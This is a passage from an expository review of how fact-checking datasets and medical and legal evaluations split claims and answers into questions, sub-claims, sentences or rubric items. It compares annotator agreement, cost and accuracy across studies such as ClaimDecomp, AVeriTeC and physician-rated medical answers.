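The main labels come from the datasets' reference answers. Zhang also used a set of 60 items labelled by a single author, who was less strict about completeness. On those items, splitting the candidate answer did slightly better than the holistic judgment for every judge, the reverse of the result on the main labels. The better method may therefore depend on how strictly a project defines "supported", although 60 items labelled by one person are too few to settle it. Human annotators could also respond differently from models, since they get tired, skim long texts and take time to search for evidence.

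## Fact-checking public claims through questions and sub-claims

A politician's claim can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Joe Biden once cited statistics that were individually correct but not directly comparable, because they covered different periods. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim half-true. An annotator who looked up each number separately would have passed the claim. A project that checks public claims in parts therefore needs questions about what the speaker left out as well as what the speaker said.

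The example comes from *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022). Freelancers read a claim and the paragraph in which PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers justified their rating, then wrote the yes-or-no questions that the paragraph answers. They also recorded each answer as yes, no or unknown, and marked the words that prompted the question. Their instructions were to cover every assertion in the claim without making the questions too specific. For example, "Did unemployment fall over this period?" was better than asking whether it fell by 5% over six years, because the fact-checker probably started from the broader question.

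The ClaimDecomp dataset has 6,555 questions about 1,200 claims. Two freelancers were assigned to each claim, and each wrote an average of 2.7 questions per claim. Chen and colleagues kept only claims with at least four verbs, since a claim that depends on one statistic has few parts to split.

### Literal and implied questions

In January 2021, a Facebook post accused Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, of buying $1.25 million of Tesla stock a day before Biden ordered the government to switch to electric vehicles. An annotator wrote three questions about it:

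| Question | Answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Did Pelosi buy that much Tesla stock the day before the order? | Unknown | Literal |
| Does the order require all federal vehicles to be electric? | Unknown | Literal |
| Were the purchases improper insider trading? | No | Implied |

Asking an implied question takes outside knowledge, while asking a literal one only requires reading the claim. The post about Pelosi's Tesla stock purchases and Biden's policy does not mention insider trading. To ask about it, a checker has to know that politicians may learn of policies early, see that this policy could help Tesla, and realise that the post implies a link between the two. PolitiFact found that Pelosi had reported transactions in Tesla stock, but that the post misrepresented both the purchases and Biden's policy to suggest insider trading.

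Chen and colleagues sorted the implied questions by the knowledge they require. About 39% need knowledge of a subject, for example to judge whether an election result can move the stock market. Another 38% need the background to the claim, and 17% concern what the speaker was hinting at, as in the Tesla post. The remaining 7% are checks on the statistics, such as whether the country with the most gun deaths also has the highest rate. On average, a claim had about two literal questions and one implied question. Just over half the words in the literal questions also appeared in the claim, compared with 28% for the implied ones.

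Chen and colleagues trained T5, a language model older than ChatGPT, to write the questions and tested how many it could recover from the claim alone. The better version recovered 74% of the literal questions and 18% of the implied ones. Adding PolitiFact's paragraph raised these figures to 95% and 50%. Current models know much more about politics and would probably do better from the claim alone, but they couldn't infer the contents of a particular stock filing from general knowledge.

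This makes it hard to split a claim before researching it. A checker needs some evidence to know which questions to ask, but needs questions to find that evidence. Chen and colleagues suggest alternating between asking questions and gathering evidence. Their freelancers did not face this problem, because a professional had already done the research. ClaimDecomp therefore shows that people can break a finished fact-check into parts, which is much easier than checking a new claim.

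### Pay, agreement and usefulness

The freelancers had experience in literature or politics and earned $1.75 per claim. Chen and colleagues put this at about $30 an hour, which implies three and a half minutes per claim. Based on the speeds the freelancers reported, they earned between $18 and $50 an hour, which implies roughly two to six minutes per claim. Two people worked on each claim, so the questions cost $3.50 per claim, plus the cost of a paid trial in which eight of the 14 applicants qualified.

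The usual agreement coefficients do not work when annotators write their own questions. Three of the researchers instead compared the questions two annotators wrote for each of 50 claims and counted those whose meaning the other annotator's questions did not cover. On average, 18.4% had no match. The share was 26.1% for whichever annotator had written more questions and 8.5% for the other, so a project that keeps only the longer list misses few questions. These percentages are approximate because the three researchers agreed only moderately on what counted as a match (Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for several annotators, was 0.52). They also measure agreement only on which questions to ask, and two people can still answer the same question differently.

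Chen and colleagues ran a user study on 42 claims that an earlier project, QABriefs, had also covered. Crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5 how much each set of questions would help them judge the claim. ClaimDecomp's questions averaged 3.60 and QABriefs' averaged 2.88, a statistically significant difference. The QABriefs questions often asked for general background. For a claim that a congressman had taken money from payday lenders, one was "What are Payday lenders?", while ClaimDecomp asked whether he had received the money. The crowdworkers saw no answers and gave no verdicts, so the study doesn't establish that ClaimDecomp's questions helped anyone judge the claims more accurately.

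The annotators' questions helped software find evidence in PolitiFact's full articles, which average 12 paragraphs. The best program scored an F1 of 59.6 at picking out the relevant paragraphs when it searched with the questions, while the best score using only the claim was 40.9. People scored 69.0 on a slightly different version of the task.

### Counting the yes answers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the answers alone could reproduce PolitiFact's rating. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "pants on fire" through "false", "barely true", "half-true" and "mostly true" to "true". The aggregation rule takes the share of questions answered yes and divides the range from 0 to 1 into six equal bands, one per label. On 50 claims, it did as follows:

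| Method | Exact label correct | Average distance from the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes answers | 29% | 1.05 labels |
| Share of yes answers, after a researcher removed irrelevant questions | 45% | 0.73 labels |
| Always choosing the most common label | 23% | 1.31 labels |
| Random choice, following how common each label is | 18% | 1.68 labels |

The gap between 29% and 23% could easily be due to chance with so few claims, although the rule's errors were also smaller on average. Removing irrelevant questions helped much more, even though the researcher removed only 0.3 per claim.

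Some errors came from giving every question the same weight. A claim about how the stock market reacted to three presidents' elections had two yes and two no answers, so its rating under the rule was half-true, while PolitiFact rated it barely true. Other errors came from how the questions were worded. If a claim is that someone implied something and the question asks whether they did *not* imply it, a yes counts in the claim's favour when it should count against it.

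The rule also cannot rate a claim "false" or "half-true" if the claim has three questions, which is a typical number. Such a claim can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which correspond to "pants on fire", "barely true", "mostly true" and "true". Because the rule counts "unknown" as "no", the Tesla post scores 0 with only one definite no.

### AVeriTeC's annotation platform

The next project had annotators find the evidence themselves. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. They wanted to avoid three faults of earlier datasets: claims that nobody could understand without the original article, evidence that did not justify the verdict, and evidence published after the claim. They built their own annotation platform and supplied it to Appen, a company that provides annotators. The work had three main phases,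 with a different person handling the claim in each:

1. An annotator extracts the claim from the fact-checking article and adds missing context. "We have 21 million unemployed", for example, needs a country. The annotator also records the speaker, publisher, date and place.
2. A second annotator writes questions and answers them from the web, with a link to a source for each answer. The fact-checking article can guide the questions but cannot serve as evidence, and the platform's search bar shows only pages dated before the claim. The annotator then gives a provisional verdict.
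3. A third annotator sees the claim with its questions and answers, but not the article, and gives a verdict with a written justification.

If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat the second and third phases. If the verdicts still differ, the claim is dropped. About 27% of the claims in the finished dataset needed the repeat.

The third phase is a good test of whether a split has lost anything. Someone who has read the full article may not notice that they are relying on a fact no question covers, but someone who sees only the questions and answers will probably notice the gap. The date filter worked less well because Google sometimes misdates pages, and around 6% of the answers in one part of the data came from fact-checking sites.

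Schlichtkrull and colleagues spent €40,835 on crowdworkers for AVeriTeC, or €8.94 for each claim in the final dataset. This includes repeated work and dropped claims, but not the cost of building the platform. The cost per claim is well over twice ClaimDecomp's $3.50, which makes sense because AVeriTeC's annotators had to find sources on the web.

### From answers to a verdict

AVeriTeC's annotators search for evidence by answering separate questions about a claim, then read all the answers together and choose one verdict for the whole claim: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last label includes claims that are technically true but leave out important context, such as a statement that a politician has never lost an election when she has only run unopposed.

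Under the guidelines, annotators separate independent statements, such as one about productivity in Scotland and another about productivity in Wales, but keep "X happened because Y" whole and judge whether Y caused X. The claim that the minister resigned because of the report would therefore fail even though both events happened. Other claims whose parts are too connected to separate follow the weakest-link rule with a third possible answer. One refuted part makes the whole claim refuted, and a supported part plus an undecided one gives "not enough evidence".

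To measure agreement, a second group of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims, starting from the questions. Randolph's kappa was 0.619, which with four labels means the two groups gave the same verdict on about 71% of claims. Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for "refuted" being by far the most common label, was 0.503. Agreement on new claims would probably be lower, because these 100 came from a set that excluded claims on which annotators kept disagreeing.

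The two groups often reached the same verdict by asking different questions. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one annotator looked up the country's rank in Africa and another looked up the litres drunk per person. Both approaches may be valid, so low overlap between two annotators' questions is weak evidence that either did poor work.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tried a fixed rule. A model labelled each question-answer pair as supporting the claim, refuting it or neither, and the rule declared "conflicting evidence" whenever a claim had at least one supporting and one refuting pair. Even with the annotators' own questions and answers, this verdict was correct for only 10% of the claims that received it. The model often mistook harmless context for refutation, and one such mistake is enough to change a supported claim's verdict.

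Software was worse than people at writing good questions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 cases by hand. Searching with the claim and machine-written questions found useful evidence in nine of them, and the researchers estimated that using the annotators' questions would have found it in 16.

Automatic systems have improved a great deal since then. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists results on 500 AVeriTeC claims, where the best system, HerO, gave the correct verdict 75.2% of the time and another, InFact, 72.4%. A second group of annotators matched the dataset's verdicts about as often. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.2% without any evidence, while answering "refuted" every time would have scored 61%. Accuracy on the verdict does not show whether a system found the right evidence, which is much of what a human fact-checker needs from it.

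### Splitting rumours into sub-claims

Researchers have disagreed about whether splitting a claim helps a language model verify it. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) suspected that this depends on the evidence attached to each part. They used an OpenAI model and FActScore's method to split 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during five breaking news events, then checked the resulting 1,169 sub-claims by hand. The evidence came from news articles published within two days of each event.

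Three PhD students in computer science read the articles, highlighted the relevant sentences in a different colour for each sub-claim, and labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified. Every sub-claim started as unverified and stayed that way if the articles contained no evidence or contradicted each other. Most sub-claims had one annotator. On the 300 that had more than one, agreement was 0.81 on Bennett's S, which corrects for chance in the same way as Randolph's kappa. With three labels, this corresponds to annotators giving the same answer about 87% of the time.

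That is higher than AVeriTeC's 71%, but it doesn't show that splitting raises agreement. Akhter and colleagues gave their annotators the sub-claims and the articles, while AVeriTeC's annotators had to write questions, search the web and choose between four labels. The students agreed less about which sentences to highlight than about the labels.

Even the annotation guidelines contain a faulty split. Their first example is a claim that a prime minister announced a lockdown and a curfew because of rising COVID-19 cases. The two sub-claims are that the prime minister announced a nationwide curfew and that the curfew was a response to rising cases. The split adds the word "nationwide" and omits the lockdown. Both sub-claims pass in the example, and they would pass even if the prime minister had never announced a lockdown.

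### How one false part affects a rumour

The rumours already had their own labels from an earlier project, so they can be compared with the labels on their parts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | True | Unverified | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 rumours | 193 (48.4%) | 125 (31.3%) | 81 (20.3%) |
| 1,169 sub-claims | 674 (57.7%) | 398 (34.0%) | 97 (8.3%) |

The proportion of rumours that are false is more than twice the proportion of sub-claims that are false. Even if all 97 false sub-claims belonged to the 81 false rumours, those rumours would average only 1.2 false sub-claims each. Rumours average 2.9 sub-claims overall, so unless false rumours are unusually short, most of their sub-claims are true or at least not known to be false.

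This is roughly the pattern we would expect if one false part makes a whole rumour false. If each part had an independent 8.3% chance of being false, about 23% of three-part rumours would contain at least one false part, close to the 20.3% of rumours that were false. Reporting only the share of false parts would greatly understate how many rumours were false.

The weakest-link rule does not always hold in this dataset. One rumour reported that a Germanwings Airbus carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Three of its four sub-claims were true, but the fourth was false because there were 150 people on board. The rumour is still labelled "true", and Akhter and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the post probably appeared very early and the crash mattered more than the exact number. The same error would matter much more in a rumour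 about the death toll.

### Matched and repeated evidence

Akhter and colleagues then asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open language model, to use the material to judge whether each rumour was true or false. They compared two ways of presenting the evidence. With matched evidence, each sub-claim came with only the sentences the annotators had highlighted for it. The sub-claim about 148 people, for instance, came with a sentence giving 144 passengers and six crew. With repeated evidence, the full evidence for the rumour appeared after every sub-claim, and the model had to work out which sentences applied to each one.

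They also varied the labels on the sub-claims. In some runs they gave the model the annotators' labels, which were treated as correct. In others they gave it no labels, or labels predicted by Qwen3-14B itself or by a graph neural network, a smaller trained model that connects the news evidence with the Twitter discussion. The scores below are F1 out of 100, averaged so that true and false rumours count equally. Without splitting, the model scored 56.4.

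| Labels on the sub-claims | Matched evidence | Repeated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True labels from annotators | 62.7 | 58.7 |
| No labels | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 59.6 | 43.4 |
| Predicted by the graph neural network | 58.4 | 44.2 |

With true labels, matched evidence raised the score by a statistically significant 6.3 points over the unsplit rumour. Repeated evidence raised it by 2.3 points, which was not significant. Matched evidence without labels scored slightly lower than the unsplit rumour, so the highlighted sentences alone do not explain the gain.

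The effect was largest with predicted labels, where the score was 14 to 16 points lower with repeated evidence than with matched evidence. Errors carried over from the sub-claims therefore did much more harm when the model could not easily compare a label with the relevant evidence. The predicted-label results are less certain than the others because they appear to come only from a test portion with about 55 true or false rumours, compared with 274 in the full set. Comparing them with the rows above is risky for that reason, but comparing the two columns within a row should be fairer.

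The matched condition also relied on people, even when a model predicted the labels. People had selected the sentences to justify their own labels, so a wrong prediction appeared next to evidence chosen by someone who knew the better answer. An annotation tool in which people highlight evidence could provide this benefit, but a system that has to find its own evidence might not.

Other differences could also have affected the results. Repeating the evidence made the input much longer, and Akhter and colleagues cut off anything beyond the model's limit. They also told the model not to require perfection when judging unsplit rumours, but to weigh the sub-claims by importance when judging split ones. Zhang's comparison of atomic and holistic judgments avoided this problem by matching the instructions.

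Results from two other datasets suggest the same conclusion, although neither dataset has hand-matched evidence or labelled sub-claims. Splitting with repeated evidence lowered F1 from 75.5 to 68.8 on 1,181 complex claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and made no significant difference on 163 claims about COVID-19.

### Abstaining or giving a wrong label

Qwen3-14B was much better than the graph neural network at labelling sub-claims, with an F1 of 56.9 against 45.8. But with matched evidence, their labels led to almost equally good final verdicts. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the models' different mistakes. The graph neural network often abstained, marking 35% of sub-claims unverified and only 5% false. Qwen3-14B marked 16% unverified and 24% false, and many of its "false" labels were wrong.

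Suppose a checker cannot tell whether the Germanwings plane crashed in southern France. If it answers "unverified", the model that gives the final verdict can still use the evidence and three other parts. If it wrongly answers "false", it gives that model false information and a reason to reject a true rumour. Under a strict weakest-link rule, that one answer is enough to reject the rumour.

Abstaining can also leave false sub-claims undetected. The graph neural network found only about 4% of them, while Qwen3-14B found 31%. A checker that marked everything unverified would never mislead anyone, but it would miss the one false part that makes a rumour false. Abstention is most useful when it sends the sub-claim to a person or prompts another search.

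Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining significantly reduces error propagation, but their evidence is thin. The two checkers differ in many ways besides how often they abstain, and the graph neural network's score with matched evidence varied by about 12 points between runs. With repeated evidence, its abstentions made almost no difference. The detailed error rates also imply that about 21% of the test sub-claims were false, but the figure is 9% according to the published labels. A cleaner test would start from the annotators' labels, change some to "unverified" in one version and to the wrong answer in another, and compare how much error propagates in each.

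### A model gave the final verdict

People labelled the sub-claims in this study, but a language model combined them into a verdict on each rumour. The results therefore do not show how well a journalist would judge the rumours using the same labels and highlighted sentences, or whether splitting rumours into sub-claims would save time. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether sub-claims would help fact-checkers or just give them more to read.

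Using a single model also limits the findings. The researchers first tried Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning 14B, but neither could handle the structured input. A stronger model might find the relevant sentences even in repeated evidence, which would shrink the gap between the two conditions. The model had to answer true or false, so Akhter and colleagues left out the 125 unverified rumours, nearly a third of the total. Those are the cases where a fact-checker would most need to know which part of the rumour is unresolved.

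Even with the annotators' labels and matched evidence, the model scored only 62.7. Either the verdicts on the parts often don't determine the verdict on the rumour, as in the Germanwings case, or the model combined them poorly. The study did not test a fixed aggregation rule or a human judge on the same labels, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Applying the weakest-link rule to the 274 true or false rumours would need no new annotation and would show how many are decided by a single false part.

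## Physicians rating medical answers whole and sentence by sentence

We can't tell from the fact-checking projects above whether splitting makes people agree more, because none of them had people judge the same text both whole and in parts. Two studies did, one with summaries and one with medical answers. In both, people agreed more about accuracy when they rated smaller pieces, but in the medical study they agreed much less about relevance.

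### Rating summaries clause by clause

People who evaluate a long summary usually give it a single overall rating. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) reported in *LongEval* that 37 of 44 papers with human evaluations of long summaries did this. They then collected both overall ratings and ratings of smaller parts for 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The ratings measured faithfulness, meaning whether the source document supports the summary.

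Krishna and colleagues split each summary sentence at conjunctions and punctuation. Three freelancers marked each piece, often a single clause, as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful pieces. Other annotators rated the summaries whole. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same story summary was 18.5 for whole ratings and 6.8 for split ratings. For article summaries, it was 11.8 for whole ratings and 7.3 for split ratings. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

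Part of this gain is arithmetic, because some mistakes cancel out when an annotator averages many yes-or-no answers. The ratings of whole article summaries also used only five levels, which are 25 points apart if spread evenly from 0 to 100. If two annotators choose the same level and the third chooses the next one, the standard deviation is already about 12 points. Agreement on individual clauses is therefore better evidence. All three annotators gave the same answer on 82% of the story clauses and 74% of the article clauses, while random guessing would give 25%.

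Krishna and colleagues also tested having annotators rate only a random half of the clauses. The resulting ranking of summaries was close to the full ranking (Kendall's tau was 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30–40%. They warned that a partial check might miss problems in summaries with very few errors, though the systems they tested made many errors.

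### Six physicians and 300 answers

Medical answers are a harder test because even experts often disagree about them. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), agreement between medical annotators was slight to fair in two batches of answers and fairly low in the other two. With their framework *LONGQAEVAL*, also called CQA-Eval, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether splitting the judgment would help, including with qualities other than accuracy.

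Bologna and colleagues used 100 questions that patients had asked on an online health platform. The questions came from *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that includes answers written by doctors. They added answers from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which newer models have since overtaken. This made 300 answers, but they dropped four of Llama's that were cut off.

Six physicians, whom they hired through the freelance site Upwork, rated three qualities on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree":

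- **Correctness:** the answer fits current medical knowledge.
- **Relevance:** it addresses the patient's question.
- **Risk disclosure:** it tells the patient about risks and contraindications, which are reasons not to use a treatment.

Bologna and colleagues divided the physicians into two groups of three and gave each group all the answers to 50 questions, so three physicians rated each answer. In the whole format, a physician read the answer and rated it once on each quality. In the sentence format, the physician saw the same answer with one sentence highlighted and rated that sentence in context. Physicians rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, which covered most of the text because three quarters of the answers had fewer than eight sentences.

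Bologna and colleagues are inconsistent about who rated what. They write that each physician rated half of their 150 answers in each format, but the batches they describe contain all 150 answers in both formats, and the schedule has physicians return to answers they had already rated in the other format. Each physician therefore probably rated every answer twice, once in each format. That would rule out differences between physicians as the cause of the results, though some physicians may have remembered their earlier ratings. The schedule alternated between the formats to limit order effects.

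For the analysis, Bologna and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to agree, neutral and disagree. They also combined the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on each answer's correctness, relevance and risk disclosure. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as disclosing risk if any sentence mentioned one.

| Agreement (Randolph's kappa) | Whole answer | Individual sentences | Verdict combined from sentences |
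|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Risk disclosure | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Sentences and answers are different units, so the last column is the fairer comparison with ratings of whole answers. But one is still a choice between two options and the other a choice between three. Before correcting for chance, physicians agreed on correctness about 83% of the time when rating whole answers and 94% of the time with combined verdicts. For relevance, agreement fell from about 81% to 65%.

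The two sentence-level figures for risk disclosure, 0.43 and 0.27, both correspond to raw agreement of 62–64%, so they differ mainly because of the number of options. Bologna and colleagues reasonably decline to conclude that splitting improved agreement on risk.

### Why relevance is hard to judge by sentence

One patient asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she became pregnant. The doctor replied that the drug is not an antibiotic, described what it treats, and warned of severe birth defects.

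The sentence saying that Accutane is not an antibiotic answers only half of the question. Bologna and colleagues define a relevant answer as one that addresses all the patient's concerns, gives the requested details and leaves out unrelated information. One physician might mark the sentence relevant because it answers part of the question, while another might object that it doesn't mention the baby. They could also disagree about whether the sentence on severe acne is useful background or a digression. A physician rating the whole answer only has to decide whether it addresses both concerns.

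An answer passed if it had one relevant sentence, so many of these differences should not have affected the combined verdict. Two physicians still reached opposite verdicts about 35% of the time, which means one of them found no relevant sentence at all. They were probably using different standards for relevance, and a clearer definition might have helped.

Agreement on whole-answer relevance also depends heavily on the rating scale. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care, two clinicians rated relevance from 1 to 6. They gave the same rating only 32.5% of the time but were within one point 92.5% of the time. Merging a five-point scale into three points, as Bologna and colleagues did, hides many such small differences.

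### Missing warnings and faults between sentences

Risk disclosure is also difficult to rate because a physician can't highlight a missing warning. To notice the omission, the physician has to think of the risks that apply and look for each one. The combined verdict doesn't help, since an answer that mentions dry skin but not birth defects would pass.

When physicians rated six answers again at the end of the study, they repeated their own whole-answer ratings for risk disclosure only 47% of the time and their sentence ratings 67% of the time. For correctness, they repeated 97% of their whole-answer ratings and 86% of their sentence ratings, and for relevance, 86% and 64%. Six answers are too few to compare the formats, but the 47% suggests that the question about risk was unclear or very hard to answer.

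Bologna and colleagues suggest that future studies try risk checklists. K-QA already has something similar, since its doctors split each reference answer into about eight statements and marked each one "Must Have" or "Nice to Have". Checking a new answer against the "Must Have" statements makes a missing warning count as a failed item, much as splitting the reference answer did in Zhang's experiment.

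Most of the work went into writing and reviewing the 201 reference answers, which took roughly 400 hours, or two hours each. Splitting the answers into statements took about 30 hours and marking the statements about 20, or 15 minutes per answer in total. Manes and colleagues put the total cost at about $29,500, or nearly $150 per answer. That is a lot for a single evaluation but more reasonable if a project reuses the list for many models.

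Some evidence suggests that rubrics written for each case also give more stable results than general ratings. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), evaluators used both to score doctors and two AI systems in simulated consultations. For ten scenarios, two different actors played the patient. Rankings of the doctors and AI systems were fairly consistent across the two actors under the case-specific rubrics, with Kendall's tau between 0.545 and 0.915, and more variable under the general ratings. This comparison reflects differences between the consultations as well as disagreement between raters.

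Splitting can also hide a fault that appears only when two sentences are read together, and Bologna and colleagues give dosages as an example. In K-QA, a doctor recommended that a diabetic patient with high blood pressure take either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two types of blood pressure drug, but not both. If an answer recommends an ACE inhibitor in one sentence and an ARB in the next, each sentence is correct alone, but a patient who follows both takes a combination the doctor advised against. Manes and colleagues' annotators therefore kept "either ACE or ARBs, but not both" as one statement.

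A physician who sees the whole answer may notice such a conflict, but the sentence format has no obvious place to record it. Bologna and colleagues respond that sentence ratings of risk were equivalent to whole-answer ratings, but in their data the doctors' answers scored 0.03 for risk disclosure when rated whole and 0.29 when rated by sentence.

### How much agreement on correctness is worth

The physicians found very few mistakes, which makes high agreement on correctness easy to reach. These are the average scores for each source of answers, with 1 as the best possible score:

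| Source of answer | Average length in tokens | Correctness: whole / by sentence | Relevance: whole / by sentence | Risk disclosure: whole / by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 170 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.31 |
| Doctors | 106 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.29 |

If the physicians had marked answers correct at random, at the rates in the sentence column (98% for GPT-4, 93% for Llama and 99% for the doctors' answers), any two of them would have agreed about 94% of the time. That gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.87, compared with the actual 0.88. The same calculation for whole answers gives about 0.69, compared with the actual 0.74.

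This check is rough because it treats each score as the share of answers that physicians marked correct. Still, most of the apparent gain from splitting could come from physicians marking more answers correct in the sentence format. The high kappa is therefore weak evidence that two physicians would pick the same faulty sentence.

In a larger study of text with more problems, *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries against patients' records, with three clinicians per statement. Agreement was higher on atomic facts than on sentences, at 88.5% versus 84.7% for model-written summaries and 73.3% versus 66.6% for human-written ones. Smaller units therefore seem to help when experts check a text against a record.

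But on statements that at least one clinician marked "Not Supported", agreement was only 31–34%, whatever the unit. Choosing statements this way automatically lowers the figure. If one clinician objects and the other two accept, only one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. However, a statement that all three rejected would count as 100%, so an average near 33% suggests that unanimous objections were uncommon and that the clinicians agreed mostly on which statements to accept.

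### Short answers and correctness scores

The two formats also ranked the sources differently. The doctors' answers had the lowest correctness score when physicians rated them whole (0.78) and the highest when they rated them sentence by sentence (0.99). Under the weakest-link rule, a score of 0.99 means the physicians almost never found an incorrect sentence in the doctors' answers.

Bologna and colleagues suspect that length influenced the ratings of whole answers. The doctors wrote the shortest answers, and the physicians rating them may have mistaken extra detail for accuracy. Rating one sentence at a time might have helped them separate the two. The lengths fit this hypothesis only partly. GPT-4's answers were just 18 tokens longer than the doctors' on average but scored 0.14 higher. Llama's were another 46 tokens longer but scored almost the same as GPT-4's.

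Length may matter mainly when answers are very short. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* reports that satisfaction rose with the length of clinicians' replies, which averaged 254 characters. Length had no significant effect on satisfaction with AI replies, which averaged 1,471 characters. The study measured satisfaction, which can differ from correctness.

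In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026) had three orthopaedic surgeons score the accuracy of 130 whole answers about hip replacement. GPT-4o's answers were the longest, averaging 78 words, and scored highest, at 3.69 out of 4. Answers from Consensus Premium, a product that draws on research papers, were the shortest, averaging 32 words, and scored lowest, at 2.54. This pattern doesn't establish a bias toward longer answers, because the longer answers may have been better.

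Omissions could also explain the doctors' low score. A physician may hesitate to call an answer correct if it leaves out something important, even when every sentence in it is true. The whole-answer rating would then reflect a real fault that the sentence ratings miss. Bologna and colleagues recommend sentence ratings for ranking systems on correctness, which makes sense if length misled the physicians but not if the short answers were incomplete. A follow-up study could compare ratings of the same answer with and without harmless padding, and with and without an essential fact.

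### Time and workload

Physicians took 459.8 seconds on average to rate an answer sentence by sentence and 239.3 seconds to rate it whole. At their pay of $25 an hour, each physician's rating of an answer cost about $3.19 by sentence and $1.66 whole. Checking against records is slower still. Chung and colleagues' clinicians spent 1,618 hours in total, almost two and a half minutes per judgment, while FActScore's freelancers spent less than half a minute per fact.

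After the study, the physicians rated their workload from 1 to 7. On average, they found rating sentences more mentally demanding than rating whole answers (4.50 against 4.00) and said it took more effort (4.83 against 4.00). But they felt less frustrated (1.50 against 2.50) and slightly more successful (6.33 against 6.00) when rating sentences. With only six people, these differences could easily be due to chance. During the study, they had found the instructions for whole ratings easier to follow, but were almost equally confident in both formats. One physician called the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" because rating them still meant considering the context. Another preferred the sentence format despite the extra mental effort, because it allowed more depth.

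To reduce the physicians' work, Bologna and colleagues propose rating only three sentences per answer. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six. The three-sentence scores also varied less between physicians than ratings of whole answers did for correctness and risk disclosure, and only slightly more for relevance.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the three sentences are also part of the six. Even if the ratings of an answer's sentences were unrelated to each other, the average of three would correlate at about 0.7 with the average of all six.

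The time saving is also an estimate. Bologna and colleagues drew the three ratings from finished sets of six, so no physician rated only three sentences. Half the time for all six is about 230 seconds, but a physician has to read the question and answer however many sentences they rate. If that reading takes a minute, rating three sentences would take about 260 seconds, slightly longer than a whole rating. In a separate test by Krishna and colleagues, annotators without highlighted hints took 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary but 41 seconds per clause overall, so skipping the later clauses saves less than a proportional share of the time.

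### What three sentences can miss

Suppose an answer has eight sentences, all correct except one that gives a dangerous dose. A random sample of three includes that sentence 3/8 of the time. In those cases the answer scores 2/3, and otherwise it scores 1. The average over many samples is 3/8 × 2/3 + 5/8 × 1 = 7/8, which is the true share of correct sentences. Rating only three sentences therefore preserves the average score, but it misses the dangerous dose 5/8 of the time.

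Sampling sentences also makes a system look safer than it is under the weakest-link rule. If 20 of 100 eight-sentence answers each contain one wrong sentence, 80 should pass. If physicians check three sampled sentences per answer and make no mistakes, 92.5 would pass on average. With six sampled sentences, 85 would pass.

A project could give each physician a different random sample of the sentences, as Krishna and colleagues did with clauses. If three physicians each rate three of the eight sentences, at least one of them sees the dangerous dose about 76% of the time. But in more than half of those cases only one physician sees it, so the project would need to send every flagged sentence to a second physician before rejecting the answer.

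## Lawyers scoring by rubric and by comparison

A rubric can catch omissions, such as the missing warnings that gave the physicians trouble, but the score depends heavily on who wrote the rubric and how many points they gave each item.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge answers to the same legal tasks by rubric and by pairwise comparison. The comparisons recovered the intended order of quality much better, although answer length probably explains part of that advantage.

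### How experts build a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians created its rubrics. Each criterion has positive points for something the reply should do or negative points for something it should avoid. The score is the points a reply earns divided by the most it could earn. With criteria worth 8, 5 and −6, a reply that meets the first, misses the second and commits the fault in the third scores (8 − 6) / 13, or about 15%.

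*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can replicate a machine learning paper from scratch. Its criteria form a tree. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. This is divided into individual contributions, then into more specific outcomes, until each remaining requirement, or leaf, is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

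A grader marks only the leaves, as pass or fail, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. A leaf's share of the final score is therefore the product of the shares at each level above it and its own. If a contribution has three quarters of the total weight and a leaf directly beneath it has a third of that weight, the leaf is worth a quarter of the final score.

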